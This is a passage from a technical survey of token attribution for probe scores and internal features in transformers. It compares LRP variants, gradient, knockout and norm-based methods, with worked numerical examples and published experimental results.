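which is the epsilon rule with ε = 0. The program never carries out the division, so it needs no ε to stabilize it.

The other rules come from treating certain numbers as constants, which PyTorch does with its `detach` function. The table marks these numbers with const( ).

| Operation | Modified form | What happens to relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | z · const(g(z)/z) | passes through unchanged |
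| Normalization | (h − mean) / const(σ) | ignores the divisor |
| Attention, CP-LRP | const(A) · v | goes only to the values |
| Any product, AttnLRP | ½ab + const(½ab) | half to each factor |
| Softmax, AttnLRP | no change | gradient×input |

The plain gradient that reaches an earlier position through an attention head has one term for the value and another for the key. CP-LRP keeps the value term and drops the key term. AttnLRP halves relevance at each product, so it multiplies the value term by ½ and the key term, whose relevance passes through two products, by ¼.

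The approach is also faster. Arras and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.8 to 2 times for BERT-base and about 1.5 to 1.6 times for Llama-3.2-1B over a version of LXT that calculated relevance explicitly at each layer. LXT now offers both approaches, but they need different starting values. In the gradient version, you backpropagate from s with the default value of 1, which puts w at the hidden state, and multiply by the embeddings at the end. Using s as the starting value instead would give a total of s². In the explicit version, described in LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version*, you supply the starting relevance yourself, and what PyTorch stores as the gradient is already relevance. The two are easy to mix up because an example in LXT's list of explicit functions starts from 1.

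For a probe target, the gradient version goes as follows:

1. Replace the model's nonlinear operations with the modified ones. Check that the probe score of a test sentence doesn't change.
2. Turn off gradients for the model's weights and turn them on for the input embeddings.
3. Run the text with a hook on the probe's layer that keeps the hidden state attached to the computation graph.
4. Take h at the reading position and compute s = w·h, with the same normalization and scaling as when the probe was trained. Leave out the sigmoid.
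5. Backpropagate from s, multiply each token's gradient by its embedding, and add up the coordinates in 32-bit precision.
6. Compare the sum over tokens with s.

The comparison in step 6 depends on the variant. With CP-LRP and a model without biases, the two numbers should match up to rounding. For models with biases, Arras and colleagues suggest setting all biases to zero as a test, and the sum should then match the altered model's score. An AttnLRP map can fail this test even if the code is right, because softmax absorbs relevance, so it makes sense to check the hook and the starting vector with CP-LRP before switching to AttnLRP.

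Passing the test doesn't show that the map is accurate, because a program that gave all of s to the first token would also pass. According to its list of supported models, LXT's attributions for Qwen 3 lean towards the first token, so a map for Kazei's refusal probe, which is applied to Qwen3-1.7B, would need particular care.

LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution* example computes relevance at each position and layer of a small Llama-type model, starting from the logit for "dogs", which the model predicts after "I have 5 cats and 3 dogs. My cats love to play with my". In the first layers, relevance falls on the start marker, part of "cats", the earlier "dogs" and the final "my". In later layers, nearly all of it is at the final position. The example rescales each layer to a maximum of 1, which hides any loss of relevance between layers. For a probe, omitting the rescaling would show where biases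 and softmax absorb part of s.

### Regrouped products

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions, a property called implementation invariance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's equal split violates it. Their example is the function x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If a program computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the split gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which is then split into 6 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), x₁ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each, even though the inputs, output and gradients are the same. Leave-one-out gives 24 to each input under either grouping, because setting any of them to zero makes the output zero.

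They also tested this on two trained attention models without softmax, which share their weights and classify images of handwritten digits. One model computes (QKᵀ)V and the other computes Q(KᵀV), which are equal. The AttnLRP attributions for the two models had a correlation of only 0.79, whereas integrated gradients gave identical maps. The attribution target was a class output.

Ordinary attention has a softmax between the two products, so they can't be regrouped that way. You et al. acknowledge that this prevents a direct test and say only that standard attention may have the same problem. Comparing tokens within one model avoids some of the difficulty, because the grouping is the same for every token in the prompt. The exact shares still depend on how the code groups the products, so it would be hard to argue from them that x₃ matters twice as much as x₁.

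Treating the whole product as one operation may be a better remedy. Achtibat et al.'s rule for a product of N factors gives each factor 1/N, so x₁, x₂ and x₃ would each get 8 under either grouping. You et al. suggest something similar for transformers, with rules for larger attention blocks instead of separate rules for each step, but they don't develop such rules. CP-LRP avoids the equal split in attention, but it still requires choosing which factor to treat as a constant, and the function doesn't determine that choice either.

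### What softmax does to relevance

You et al. also object to AttnLRP's softmax rule. They argue that when all attention scores are equal, LRP still spreads relevance over the inputs, even though the uniform weights are only a default and don't reflect any evidence in the text. The formula partly avoids this, because no relevance passes through the softmax when every score xⱼ is zero. The values still receive their half of the relevance, which seems reasonable, since the head did copy their content.

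Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the rule uses the slope of softmax at the actual scores, so it misses large changes in softmax's output at scores further away. Gradient×input has the same problem when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token. Achtibat and colleagues note that such a head still passes relevance through its values. This credits the attended token for its content, but not the words that made the head attend to it.

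There is also a problem with the zero point of the scores. Softmax gives the same weights if one adds a constant c to every score. But the rule multiplies by xⱼ itself, so the relevance of score j changes by

c (R(aⱼ) − aⱼ Σₖ R(aₖ))

The changes sum to zero, so the constant moves relevance from some scores to others. In the small head, c = 10 adds 2.5 to the relevance of the comma's score and 2 to that of the score for "idiot", and takes 4.5 from that of the third token, which contributed nothing. The zero point also explains the odd negative value for "idiot" in the hand calculation. More attention to "idiot" would have raised s, but its attention score happened to be negative.

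Whether this changes the final token map depends on where the constant comes from. A bias in GPT-2's keys adds the same vector to every key, and so the same constant to all of a query's scores. The bias then absorbs the extra relevance in the keys, the changes to the query cancel, and the token map stays the same. If the constant instead comes from a component that all the token states share, no bias absorbs it, and half of the shift reaches the tokens. The comma then gets 1.25 more relevance, "idiot" gets 1 more, and the third token gets 2.25 less. Subtracting the average key from all keys before applying the rule would remove the arbitrary constant without changing the attention weights. CP-LRP avoids this problem because it never sends relevance to the scores.

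One method ignores why a head attended where it did, while the other includes this but measures it rather badly. Each variant does better on some leave-one-out and deletion tests, so experiments don't settle the choice. For a probe, I'd compute both maps. If "idiot" ranks first in both, the choice hardly matters. If a word appears only in the AttnLRP map, its relevance probably comes through queries and keys, and I'd check it with attention knockout.

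### Positions as sources

A token's position affects a probe score too, and Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier LRP methods ignore this. In GPT-2, the vector that enters the first block is the sum of a token embedding Eᵢ and a learned position vector Pᵢ. The epsilon rule for addition gives the position vector

R(Pᵢ) = Pᵢ · R(zᵢ) / (Pᵢ + Eᵢ + ε)

for each coordinate, where zᵢ is the sum. Multiplying the gradient by the token embedding alone leaves this part out, and the map then fails the comparison with s even if every other step is right. For a map of words, one can simply add R(Pᵢ) to the token's own share.

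Llama models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Plain AttnLRP loses no relevance at this step, because a fixed rotation is a linear layer without a bias. Bakish and colleagues instead treat the rotation as a second factor, give it half of the relevance of each rotated query and key, and collect these amounts separately for each layer. CP-LRP can't do this because it sends no relevance to queries and keys.

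They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, with the class output as the target. On one perturbation measure, where higher is better, AttnLRP scored 0.779, position relevance alone scored 0.771 and the two combined scored 0.796. Each position belongs to a token, so a map of positions still picks out words, which may explain why position relevance alone does surprisingly well.

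The combined map sums only the positive values across all coordinates and layers. This improved the results in their tests, but it makes the map poorly suited to a probe, because the total no longer equals s and a word that lowers a sentiment score can't get a negative value. Summing the signed values would solve both problems but might lose the improvement.

### Rules for single tensor operations

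LXT needs modified code for every family of models. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, propose DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. It works on the graph that PyTorch already builds to compute gradients, so the model needs no changes.

PyTorch saves only the values it needs to compute gradients. The gradient of a + b is 1 for both terms, so PyTorch doesn't save a or b, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds saved values from which it can recompute a and b. It then completes the postponed division.

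DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 nodes in the graphs of 15 models, including Llama 3.2 1B and Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention. Coverage means only that a rule exists for the node. On an image classifier, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's faithfulness score of 1.46 and ran about 60% faster, but used more memory. The faithfulness tests evaluated only explanations of model outputs. *HiLRP* (2026) takes a similar approach to vision transformers and reduces many kinds of attention to four classes of operation, so a new design built from these classes needs no new derivation.

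Before using DynamicLRP on a probe, one should look at its rule for addition, which divides relevance by absolute size:

R(a) = R · |a| / (|a| + |b|)

This avoids large shares that cancel, but it also loses the signs. If the state below supplies 5 to a coordinate and an attention block supplies −4, a relevance of 1 is split into 0.56 and 0.44, where the epsilon rule gives 5 and −4. The block's output counts against the concept but receives positive relevance. Every block's output is added to the residual stream, so this happens throughout the model. For a linear probe, the exact contribution of each block is the dot product of w with its output, and the absolute-value rule disagrees with it whenever the contributions have opposite signs. Using the epsilon rule for these additions would restore the agreement.

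## Experiments that attribute a probe or an internal feature

Most tests of the methods described so far attribute a logit or a class output, and fewer attribute an internal value, such as a probe score or a single feature's activation. A direct test of token attribution for a probe would compute the score along a probe direction at one reading position in a language model and divide it among the input tokens. It would then remove or replace tokens to check whether the score changes as predicted. Each experiment below changes or omits at least one of these steps.

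### Gradients of probing classifiers on BERT

Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, used gradients to explain probes on BERT, a 110-million-parameter model in which every token can attend to every other. They trained probes for five sentence properties, such as the tense of the main verb, on 100,000 sentences each. Every probe read the average of the token states in one layer. For a probe that chooses between classes, token i's score was

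(∂p / ∂h_avg) · hᵢ

where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer. If the probe is a logistic regression, this gradient is p(1 − p)w for the positive class. The score is then w·hᵢ times a factor that is the same for every token in the sentence. So the method gives the simple map of per-token probe scores, which shows where a property is readable. It stops at the probe's own layer and doesn't trace anything back to the input words.

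In one task, for example, the probe had to detect sentences whose two clauses were in the wrong order, such as "i cut myself and the glass broke". Some of the highest scores fell on the words "and" and "but". Mohebbi and colleagues also compared each token's state before and after they swapped the clauses. The state at the conjunction changed a lot, and the others hardly changed. But the conjunction is the same word in both versions. The order of the events makes the sentence odd, so an attribution to the input should credit the clauses and their positions.

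The probe for sentence length gave a similar result. In the upper layers, the full stop and the end-of-sentence marker received the highest scores because their states still held information about position. Reading the map as causal would wrongly suggest that full stops make sentences long.

When the researchers swapped two neighbouring words instead, the scores rose on the swapped words. In a norm-based analysis, the lengths of the attention-weighted vectors also changed mostly around the swap. In this case, the probe detects the change in the same place as its cause.

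Mohebbi and colleagues also retrained each probe on a tenth of the data and compared the new attributions with the old ones. The average correlation ranged from 0.60, for whether the object is singular or plural, to 0.84, for verb tense and swapped words. They take this as evidence that the information comes from BERT's states and not from training the probe. That seems reasonable, but a correlation of 0.60 means that two probes for the same property can highlight rather different words.

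Attribution all the way back to the input came later, in 2024, when Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to explain single MLP neurons in language models. A neuron's value before its activation function is the dot product of the normalized state with a fixed weight vector, plus any bias. So a neuron is a kind of probe learned during the model's training, and the backward pass is the same as for w.

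### Where a feature fires and what makes it fire

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) directly tested attribution with an internal target, but in an image model. They used CLIP ViT-L/14, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder on 500 million patches.

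Researchers usually interpret such a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. Han and colleagues instead attribute the feature's activation at one patch to the patches of the input image. Their method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), can use any attribution method and uses AttnLRP by default.

In one image, a feature named "Despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor, but the attribution highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the image. Someone who looked only at the most active patch might have concluded that the feature detects floors. According to the paper, the feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face.

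The paper compares attribution methods using insertion tests, which start from a blank image, add the original patches in order of attributed importance, and record how quickly the feature's activation returns. AttnLRP did better than integrated gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates contributions by masking many combinations of patches. Ordering patches by attribution also worked much better than ordering them by how active the feature was at each patch. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the margins as numbers.

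This is the best direct evidence that AttnLRP suits an internal target. An active feature has the same form as a probe score, so the main difference is the model, since CLIP's image encoder takes image patches instead of words and has no causal mask.

Han and colleagues then inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand and flagged those whose most active patches didn't match the region the attribution identified. They flagged few features before layer 9 and about 14% at layer 22. They admit this judgement is subjective. The sample is also small. If the 100 features were chosen at random, the true share at layer 22 could easily be anywhere from 8% to 22%.

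The finding suggests that colouring a text by its per-token probe scores can mislead readers about which tokens express the concept. If a toxicity probe scores 4 at "idiot" and 9 at the comma after it, the comma looks more toxic than the word, but attention has probably just moved information about the insult to the comma's position.

In a language model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the cause of a high score is always at the highlighted token or before it, whereas in CLIP it could be anywhere in the image. The 14% figure also probably understates the problem for a last-token probe, because such a probe learns to use whatever information the model has moved to the end of the text.

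In image tests by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, the quality of a relevance map depended on the feature being attributed. They applied the same relevance procedure to features from SPARC and from an earlier kind of autoencoder, and measured how well the maps matched object outlines. In CLIP, the overlap was 0.131 for SPARC's features and 0.035 for the earlier autoencoder's. In DINO, an image model trained without text, the figures were 0.137 and 0.096. Since the attribution method was the same, a poor heatmap can result from the feature itself. A poor concept direction could likewise produce a poor token map.

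### From an internal target to text tokens

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, use a setup closer to a last-token probe. Their method, ClassifSAE, trains a sparse autoencoder on the hidden state of only the token just before the model's answer. It trains a small classifier alongside the autoencoder so that a subset of the features captures what matters for the task. They then apply integrated gradients from a feature's activation to the token embeddings and sum the result over each embedding's coordinates.

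They illustrate this with Pythia-1B, which they fine-tuned to sort news stories into four topics. The model classified a report about Lithuania beating the United States at basketball as "World" instead of "Sport". Three of the selected features were active, two associated with sport and one with world news. The world news feature's attribution fell largely on "(AFP) AFP", the name of a news agency. Le Bail and colleagues suggest that this name often appears in world news, and that the feature's strong response to it caused the mistake.

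Here token attribution reveals an irrelevant cue that the feature's activation alone wouldn't, which is what a reviewer would want from it. But this is a single example, and the paper doesn't test the attributions quantitatively. A simple check would be to delete the agency's name and measure the feature again. The paper also describes gradient attributions as noisy and often diffuse.

Attributing this feature's activation is also difficult because the autoencoder keeps only the ten largest features for each text and sets the others to zero. As the input moves along the path from the baseline, a feature may enter the top ten and jump from zero to a positive value. The gradients don't capture this jump, so the token scores may not add up to the change in activation. Starting from the encoder's output before this selection would avoid the problem, which doesn't arise for a linear probe because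 it has no selection step.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* uses integrated gradients with ten points, obtained by multiplying the initial token states by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The gradient doesn't pass through the attention weights. The paper gives the example of an induction head, which continues a repeated pattern. After "A B … A", the head attends to "B" and copies it. The attribution highlights only "B", although all three tokens matter. The head attends to "B" because "A" occurs twice, and a method that treats attention weights as constant, such as CP-LRP, can't detect this.

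One can also trace many features at once. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, do this for ModernBERT, a BERT-type model that they trained to detect Alzheimer's disease. They first estimate how important each sparse feature is, then carry these values back to the input with the chain rule:

Φₖ = Σᵢ ψᵢ (∂aᵢ / ∂xₖ)

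Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, ψᵢ is its importance and xₖ is one coordinate of the input. With the ψ values held fixed, this is the gradient of a single probe whose w is the sum of the active features' encoder vectors, each multiplied by its ψ. But the importance values come from methods that explain the diagnosis, so the result shows which inputs affected the output through the features, not why a concept was present. The authors evaluate explanations by their sparseness and their stability under small changes to the input. These measures give little evidence of whether removing a highlighted word would matter.

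Popovič and Färber used a probe as the target and compared their TokenScore with two other ways of assigning the probe's prediction to tokens. In the examples they inspected, TokenScore was more often highest on a word that expressed the relation, such as "crosses", when the prediction was right.

As a broader check, they calculated how characteristic each word is of each relation and compared this with the attributions. They counted a case as strongly aligned if the rank correlation was at least 0.30 and at least half of the positive TokenScore fell on characteristic words. Overall, the alignment was weak. The scores could still be right, because the probe may rely on the names of the entities, or the heads may read the relation from a token to which an earlier layer had copied it. But the weak alignment means that a sensible-looking example is a poor guide to how the method behaves in general.

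### Nine methods on one concept vector

*SuperActivators*, by Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025), is the closest match to the problem of dividing a probe score among tokens. They trained linear separators for concepts such as sarcasm on the states of Gemma-2-9B, then attributed the match between the model's states and each separator's direction to the text tokens. They tried nine attribution methods, including integrated gradients but not layer-wise relevance propagation or attention knockout.

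The evaluation used two kinds of test. One compares the highlighted tokens with passages that people had marked as sarcastic, using an F1 score, which combines the share of highlighted tokens that people had also marked with the share of marked tokens that were highlighted. The other inserts or deletes tokens in order of importance and measures the effect on the target. A good map gives a high insertion score and a low deletion score. The table shows results for five of the methods, with the sarcasm direction as the target.

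| Method | F1 against marked passages | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.81 | 0.382 | 0.008 |
| SHAP | 0.77 | 0.384 | 0.009 |
| MFABA | 0.77 | 0.391 | 0.006 |
| LIME | 0.76 | 0.383 | 0.009 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.375 | 0.011 |

RISE, SHAP and LIME mask many combinations of tokens and measure how the target changes, while MFABA uses gradients. Integrated gradients came last of the nine methods on every measure. However, the insertion scores are close, and several of the differences are within the reported margins of error. MFABA had the best insertion and deletion scores, so the result isn't evidence against gradient methods in general. Integrated gradients may have done poorly because of its baseline or its straight path, both of which cause problems for text.

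Goldberg and colleagues then replaced the concept direction with a target computed from each text. They found the tokens with the strongest concept scores, which they call SuperActivators, and averaged those tokens' states. With this target, the F1 score of integrated gradients rose from 0.72 to 0.84, and that of RISE from 0.81 to 0.94. The other methods improved by similar amounts.

Some of this gain may come from a rule that marks every token as negative if a text has no SuperActivators. More importantly, the new target is a different vector for each text. Using it may be better for finding sarcastic passages, but it doesn't explain a fixed probe's score, so it can't show what caused a false alarm from a deployed probe.

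### Tracing a probe through a graph of features

Concept-Targeted Attribution, by Palit and colleagues, divides the probe score among thousands of small components inside the model to show how the score arises step by step.

The components come from a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse network trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Like an autoencoder, it turns the state at each position into a small number of active features. A feature active in one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This replaces the hard-to-follow MLPs with a sum of contributions that researchers can often interpret.

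The attribution graph has a node for each active feature at a particular layer and token position. The edge from one feature to a later one has the weight

Σₛ fₛ Jₛ g

where fₛ is what the earlier feature writes into layer s, Jₛ carries this to the later feature's layer and position, and g is the later feature's encoder vector. At the end of the graph, w takes the place of g. To keep the graph readable, Palit and colleagues retain the features that account for 80% of the effect on the target, and then the edges that account for 95% of what is left.

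The computation of J holds the attention weights, the normalization and the MLP nonlinearities constant. It therefore treats attention as CP-LRP does, and the graph does not show why a head attended where it did.

Token embeddings are also nodes in the graph. The paper counts them when it describes a graph's structure, but doesn't report how much of the score each token receives. Producing a token map would also require passing the score back along the edges to the embeddings and adding up what reaches each one. Part of the score would be lost, because the transcoder only approximates the MLPs and pruning removes the weaker paths.

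A probe can work well at a layer that contributes nothing to the concept, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote. Palit and colleagues therefore placed each probe at the layer where the average score of positive examples rises most steeply. For Gemma-2-2B, this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness.

### Removing the features that the graph identifies

The graphs were tested by building two for each prompt, one from the probe score and one from the logit of the next token. Features that appeared in only one of the graphs or in both were then removed, using 50 prompts per concept. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

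| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.52 | 0% | 41.87 | 0% |
| Only in the probe graph | 41.28 | 0% | 29.84 | 25% |
| Only in the logit graph | 101.82 | 100% | 41.84 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.50 | 38% | 2.93 | 67% |

Removing about 190 features from the probe graph lowered the toxicity score by 61 points and never changed the next token. Removing about 347 features from the logit graph lowered the score by less than one point, though it changed the next token every time. Since this larger removal barely affected the toxicity score, the 61-point fall wasn't simply due to damage to the model. This is strong evidence that a graph built from a logit would miss most of what produces a probe score.

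Features above layer 22 can't affect a probe at layer 22, so if the logit graph contains any, part of the separation is automatic. Raw scores have no natural zero, so the fall from 102.52 to 41.28 doesn't mean that 60% of the toxicity was removed. Comparing 41.28 with the average score of the polite rewrites would show whether the removal left some toxicity (if they average 30, say) or took the text far beyond polite (if they average 90).

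The results for truthfulness are weaker. Removing the probe-only features lowered the score by only 12 points and changed the next token in a quarter of cases. Most of the score depended on features that the two graphs shared. Palit and colleagues suggest that the model uses some of the same mechanisms to assess truth and to produce text. If so, it will be harder to separate the causes of the truthfulness score from the causes of the next token.

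Toxicity results in Llama-3.2-1B were similar to those in Gemma. The score fell from 0.43 to −0.10, and the next token never changed. For truthfulness, removing the probe-only features changed the score by just 0.001. There were only about 11 of these features, and the layer-1 probe was 55.2% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, so the method had almost nothing to explain. Any attribution method would still have produced a heatmap for this probe, which is a good reason to check a probe's accuracy before interpreting its heatmap.

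Some of the other Llama results are odd. Removing the shared features raised the toxicity score from 0.43 to 0.67. On negative reviews, removing the probe-only features moved the average sentiment score from −0.47 to 2.40. That is about five times as far from zero, although the paper describes it as the expected reduction in magnitude. The graph's edges are computed as if attention and the nonlinear steps stay fixed, but these change when hundreds of features are removed at once.

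### What the traced features respond to

For toxicity, two features in Gemma's first layer carry most of the signal. One fires on insults about mental capacity, which would include "idiot", and the other fires on expletives and slurs. Each appears in about half of the prompts. A regression that used only the presence or absence of features predicted the probe's margin with a rank correlation of up to 0.86. Its predicted margin shifted by more than 17 points when either of these two features was active.

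At such an early layer, a feature mostly reflects the word at its own position, so finding it in the graph links the score at the last token to a particular word. This is nearly a token attribution, but the regression doesn't give the size of the link in a given sentence because it describes averages over prompts.

The sentiment features were less clear-cut. The most informative one appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and fired about equally on positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect that the text is a film review. Another fires on superlatives, even when they are part of a name. A token map for this probe might well highlight words like these, which affect the score without making the review more positive. One of the main truthfulness features fires on place names, which suits a dataset containing statements such as "The capital of Japan is Osaka" but might be uninformative on other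 data.

### Probes trained to mark the words themselves

A probe can also be trained to mark the relevant words directly, which avoids the backward pass. Each token is labelled 1 if it belongs to a false or toxic word and 0 otherwise, instead of the whole text getting one label. Logistic regression then treats each token's state as a separate example, usually with extra weight on the positives because they are rare. This trains the probe to produce the map of w·hⱼ, which takes a single forward pass to compute.

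A token-level probe doesn't explain any other probe's score. Suppose the last-token toxicity probe has learned to respond to "brother". A token-level probe trained on good labels would mark "idiot" and leave "brother" blank, which correctly locates the insult. Attribution of the last-token score should instead credit "brother", because the last-token probe responded to it. A reviewer who used only the token-level map would miss this fault.

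Word order also limits token-level probes. "Berlin is the capital of France" only becomes false at "France", so a token-level probe on a causal model can't detect the falsehood before that word. Attribution from the end of the sentence can still give credit to "Berlin".

Labels for individual tokens are also scarce. Goldberg and colleagues found that many labelled tokens scored no higher than tokens from texts without the concept, but most texts with the concept had at least one token that scored clearly higher. Using only the highest-scoring tokens, they detected sarcasm in a Llama model with an F1 score of 0.87, compared with 0.68 for the last token. Sadeghi and Becker had found the opposite for truthfulness and sentiment. Sarcasm may be easier to locate in a particular phrase, while the truth of a statement often depends on the whole sentence.

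In informal tests with a small Qwen model, a token-level probe flagged most of the false words in answers like those it was trained on, but did much worse on statements in another format. It can still serve as a check on attribution. If attribution assigns a large share of a last-token score to a word that the token-level probe does not flag, that word may be an irrelevant cue. Replacing it with a neutral word will show whether the score depends on it.

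## Why knockout, norm-based and gradient scores disagree on one concept

For the same toxicity score, one method may rank a word first, another may give it a small positive share, and a third may show that the word lowered the score. All three calculations can be correct, because the methods compare the model's actual run with different alternatives or with none, and some never use the concept direction.

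### What each method changes

Geva and colleagues defined attention knockout, which stops the reading position from attending to a source token by setting the attention score between them to −∞ before softmax. Softmax then gives the token zero weight and redistributes its former weight to the other tokens in proportion to the weights they already had. The rest of the model runs as usual, and the knockout score is the drop in the target. Geva and colleagues used the output probability as the target, but using s instead makes the knockout score depend on w.

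In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) proposed value zeroing for BERT-type models, which sets a token's value vector to zero in every head of a layer but keeps the attention weights. They chose this over deleting the token because deletion changes the queries and keys, and therefore the whole attention pattern. Their score is the cosine distance between the layer's outputs with and without the change. This distance covers the entire hidden state, so it is the same for toxicity as for truthfulness. Measuring the fall in s instead would make value zeroing specific to a concept.

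Norm-based attribution scores tokens without changing the model. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) scores each token by the length of the vector it contributes, ‖Aᵢⱼ W_O vⱼ‖. Raw attention weights can mislead because BERT often gives large weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but draws only short vectors from it. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators but only −0.06 for ordinary words. Vector length therefore helps to identify tokens that receive attention but contribute little. It can't be used to tell whether a long vector has anything to do with toxicity.

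Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, take direction into account with a method called ALTI. If y is the output of the attention block and tⱼ is the vector that token j contributes to it, the token's score is

max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − tⱼ‖₁)

divided by the sum of these values over all tokens. Here ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. They avoid the ordinary length because it squares each entry, which lets a few unusually large coordinates dominate. A vector that points away from y gets little or no credit. But the comparison is with the whole output y, so ALTI doesn't depend on w either.

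| Method | What changes | Depends on w |
|---|---|---|
| Attention knockout on s | The link disappears and the other weights grow | Yes |
| Value zeroing, as published | The value becomes zero and the weights stay | No |
| Value zeroing on s | The value becomes zero and the weights stay | Yes |
| Norm-based score | Nothing | No |
| ALTI | Nothing | No |
| Attention×gradient | One weight changes slightly and the others stay | Yes |
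| Gradient at the attention score | One score changes slightly and all weights respond | Yes |

### One head and three words

Consider the text "You stupid liar." and a head at the full stop that attends only to the three words and writes straight to a toxicity probe. Let Aⱼ be the weight on word j, and let cⱼ = w·W_O vⱼ be what the word would add to s at full weight. The head contributes

c̄ = Σⱼ Aⱼcⱼ

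which is the dot product of w with the head's output. If the attention weights are held fixed, word j supplies Aⱼcⱼ of this total. For a single head of this kind, attention×gradient and CP-LRP both give this fixed-attention share, as does value zeroing with s as the target.

Knockout removes the term Aⱼcⱼ and divides the remaining weights by 1 − Aⱼ so that they sum to one again. The head then contributes (c̄ − Aⱼcⱼ) / (1 − Aⱼ), and the score falls by

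c̄ − (c̄ − Aⱼcⱼ) / (1 − Aⱼ) = [Aⱼ / (1 − Aⱼ)] (cⱼ − c̄)

A word therefore gets a positive knockout score only if its cⱼ is above the head's average. The table applies the formulas to invented numbers, with w scaled to length one.

| | "You" | "stupid" | "liar" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Projection on w (cⱼ) | 1 | 5 | 2 | |
| Length of W_O vⱼ | 10 | 5 | 2 | |
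| Fixed-attention share | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Knockout | −1.95 | 1.16 | −0.03 | −0.83 |
| Norm-based score | 6 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 7.7 |
| Gradient at the attention score | −0.78 | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0 |

The sign and relative size of the score for "You" depend on the method. "You" contributes 0.6 of the 2.3 points, so its fixed-attention share is positive. If the head can't attend to "You", "stupid" gets 0.75 of the attention and "liar" gets 0.25, and the head's contribution rises to 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 2 = 4.25. The knockout score is 2.3 − 4.25 = −1.95. The norm-based score for "You" is by far the largest of the three tokens' scores because its vector is long, even though that vector is almost at right angles to w.

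The knockout formula has an equivalent form that makes the disagreement easier to see:

knockout = Aⱼcⱼ − Aⱼ × (average cₖ of the other words)

The first term is the fixed-attention share, and the second is the increase in the other words' contributions when the freed attention is redistributed to them. For "You", the two terms give 0.6 − 0.6 × 4.25. The two methods therefore differ most on words that receive a lot of attention in a head where the other words contribute strongly.

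*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) compares the same two interventions for a head's whole output instead of one direction. If the removed and remaining values have similar averages, rescaling the weights can nearly restore the output, even when the removed tokens held much of the attention. If the averages differ, rescaling can increase the error.

Value zeroing and knockout both stop a value's content from passing through the link, and Geva and colleagues describe their blocking effect as effectively the same. But the two interventions can change a score in opposite directions, as they do for "You".

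To find out where the 2.3 points came from, a reviewer needs the fixed-attention shares, which add up to the total. Knockout predicts what would happen if the head couldn't read the word, and its scores usually don't add up to anything meaningful. A negative knockout score for "You" means only that, without the word, the head's attention would have picked up more toxicity elsewhere, not that the word carries evidence of politeness.

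For probes, knockout has the advantage that its scores don't depend on the arbitrary zero of the raw probe score, while fixed-attention shares do. Suppose all three values share a component that adds 10 to each cⱼ, perhaps because texts of this kind all score high. The fixed-attention shares become 6.6, 4.5 and 1.2, which puts "You" ahead of "stupid". The knockout scores don't change, because the shared component raises cⱼ and c̄ equally.

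### What the gradient measures

The last row of the table is the slope of s with respect to each attention score:

∂s / ∂(score of word j) = Aⱼ(cⱼ − c̄)

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) derive an equivalent formula for a logit in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Dividing the slope by 1 − Aⱼ gives exactly the knockout score, so the slope and the knockout score always have the same sign for one head.

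The slope and the knockout effect can differ greatly in size, because the slope measures the effect of a tiny change to a word's attention score, while knockout removes the word's attention altogether. "Stupid" has the largest slope in absolute value, but "You" has the largest knockout effect. When a word holds 0.99 of the attention, its knockout effect is 100 times its slope.

Attention×gradient has a different sign for "You" because it differentiates s with respect to the attention weight, after softmax, and treats the other weights as fixed. The result is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Two scores called "attention gradients" can therefore have different signs for the same word, depending on whether the program takes the derivative before or after softmax.

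Gradient×input combines both effects. If the sources are the normalized states that enter this head, and the model has no biases, an earlier word gets

Aⱼcⱼ + (attention score of j) × Aⱼ(cⱼ − c̄)

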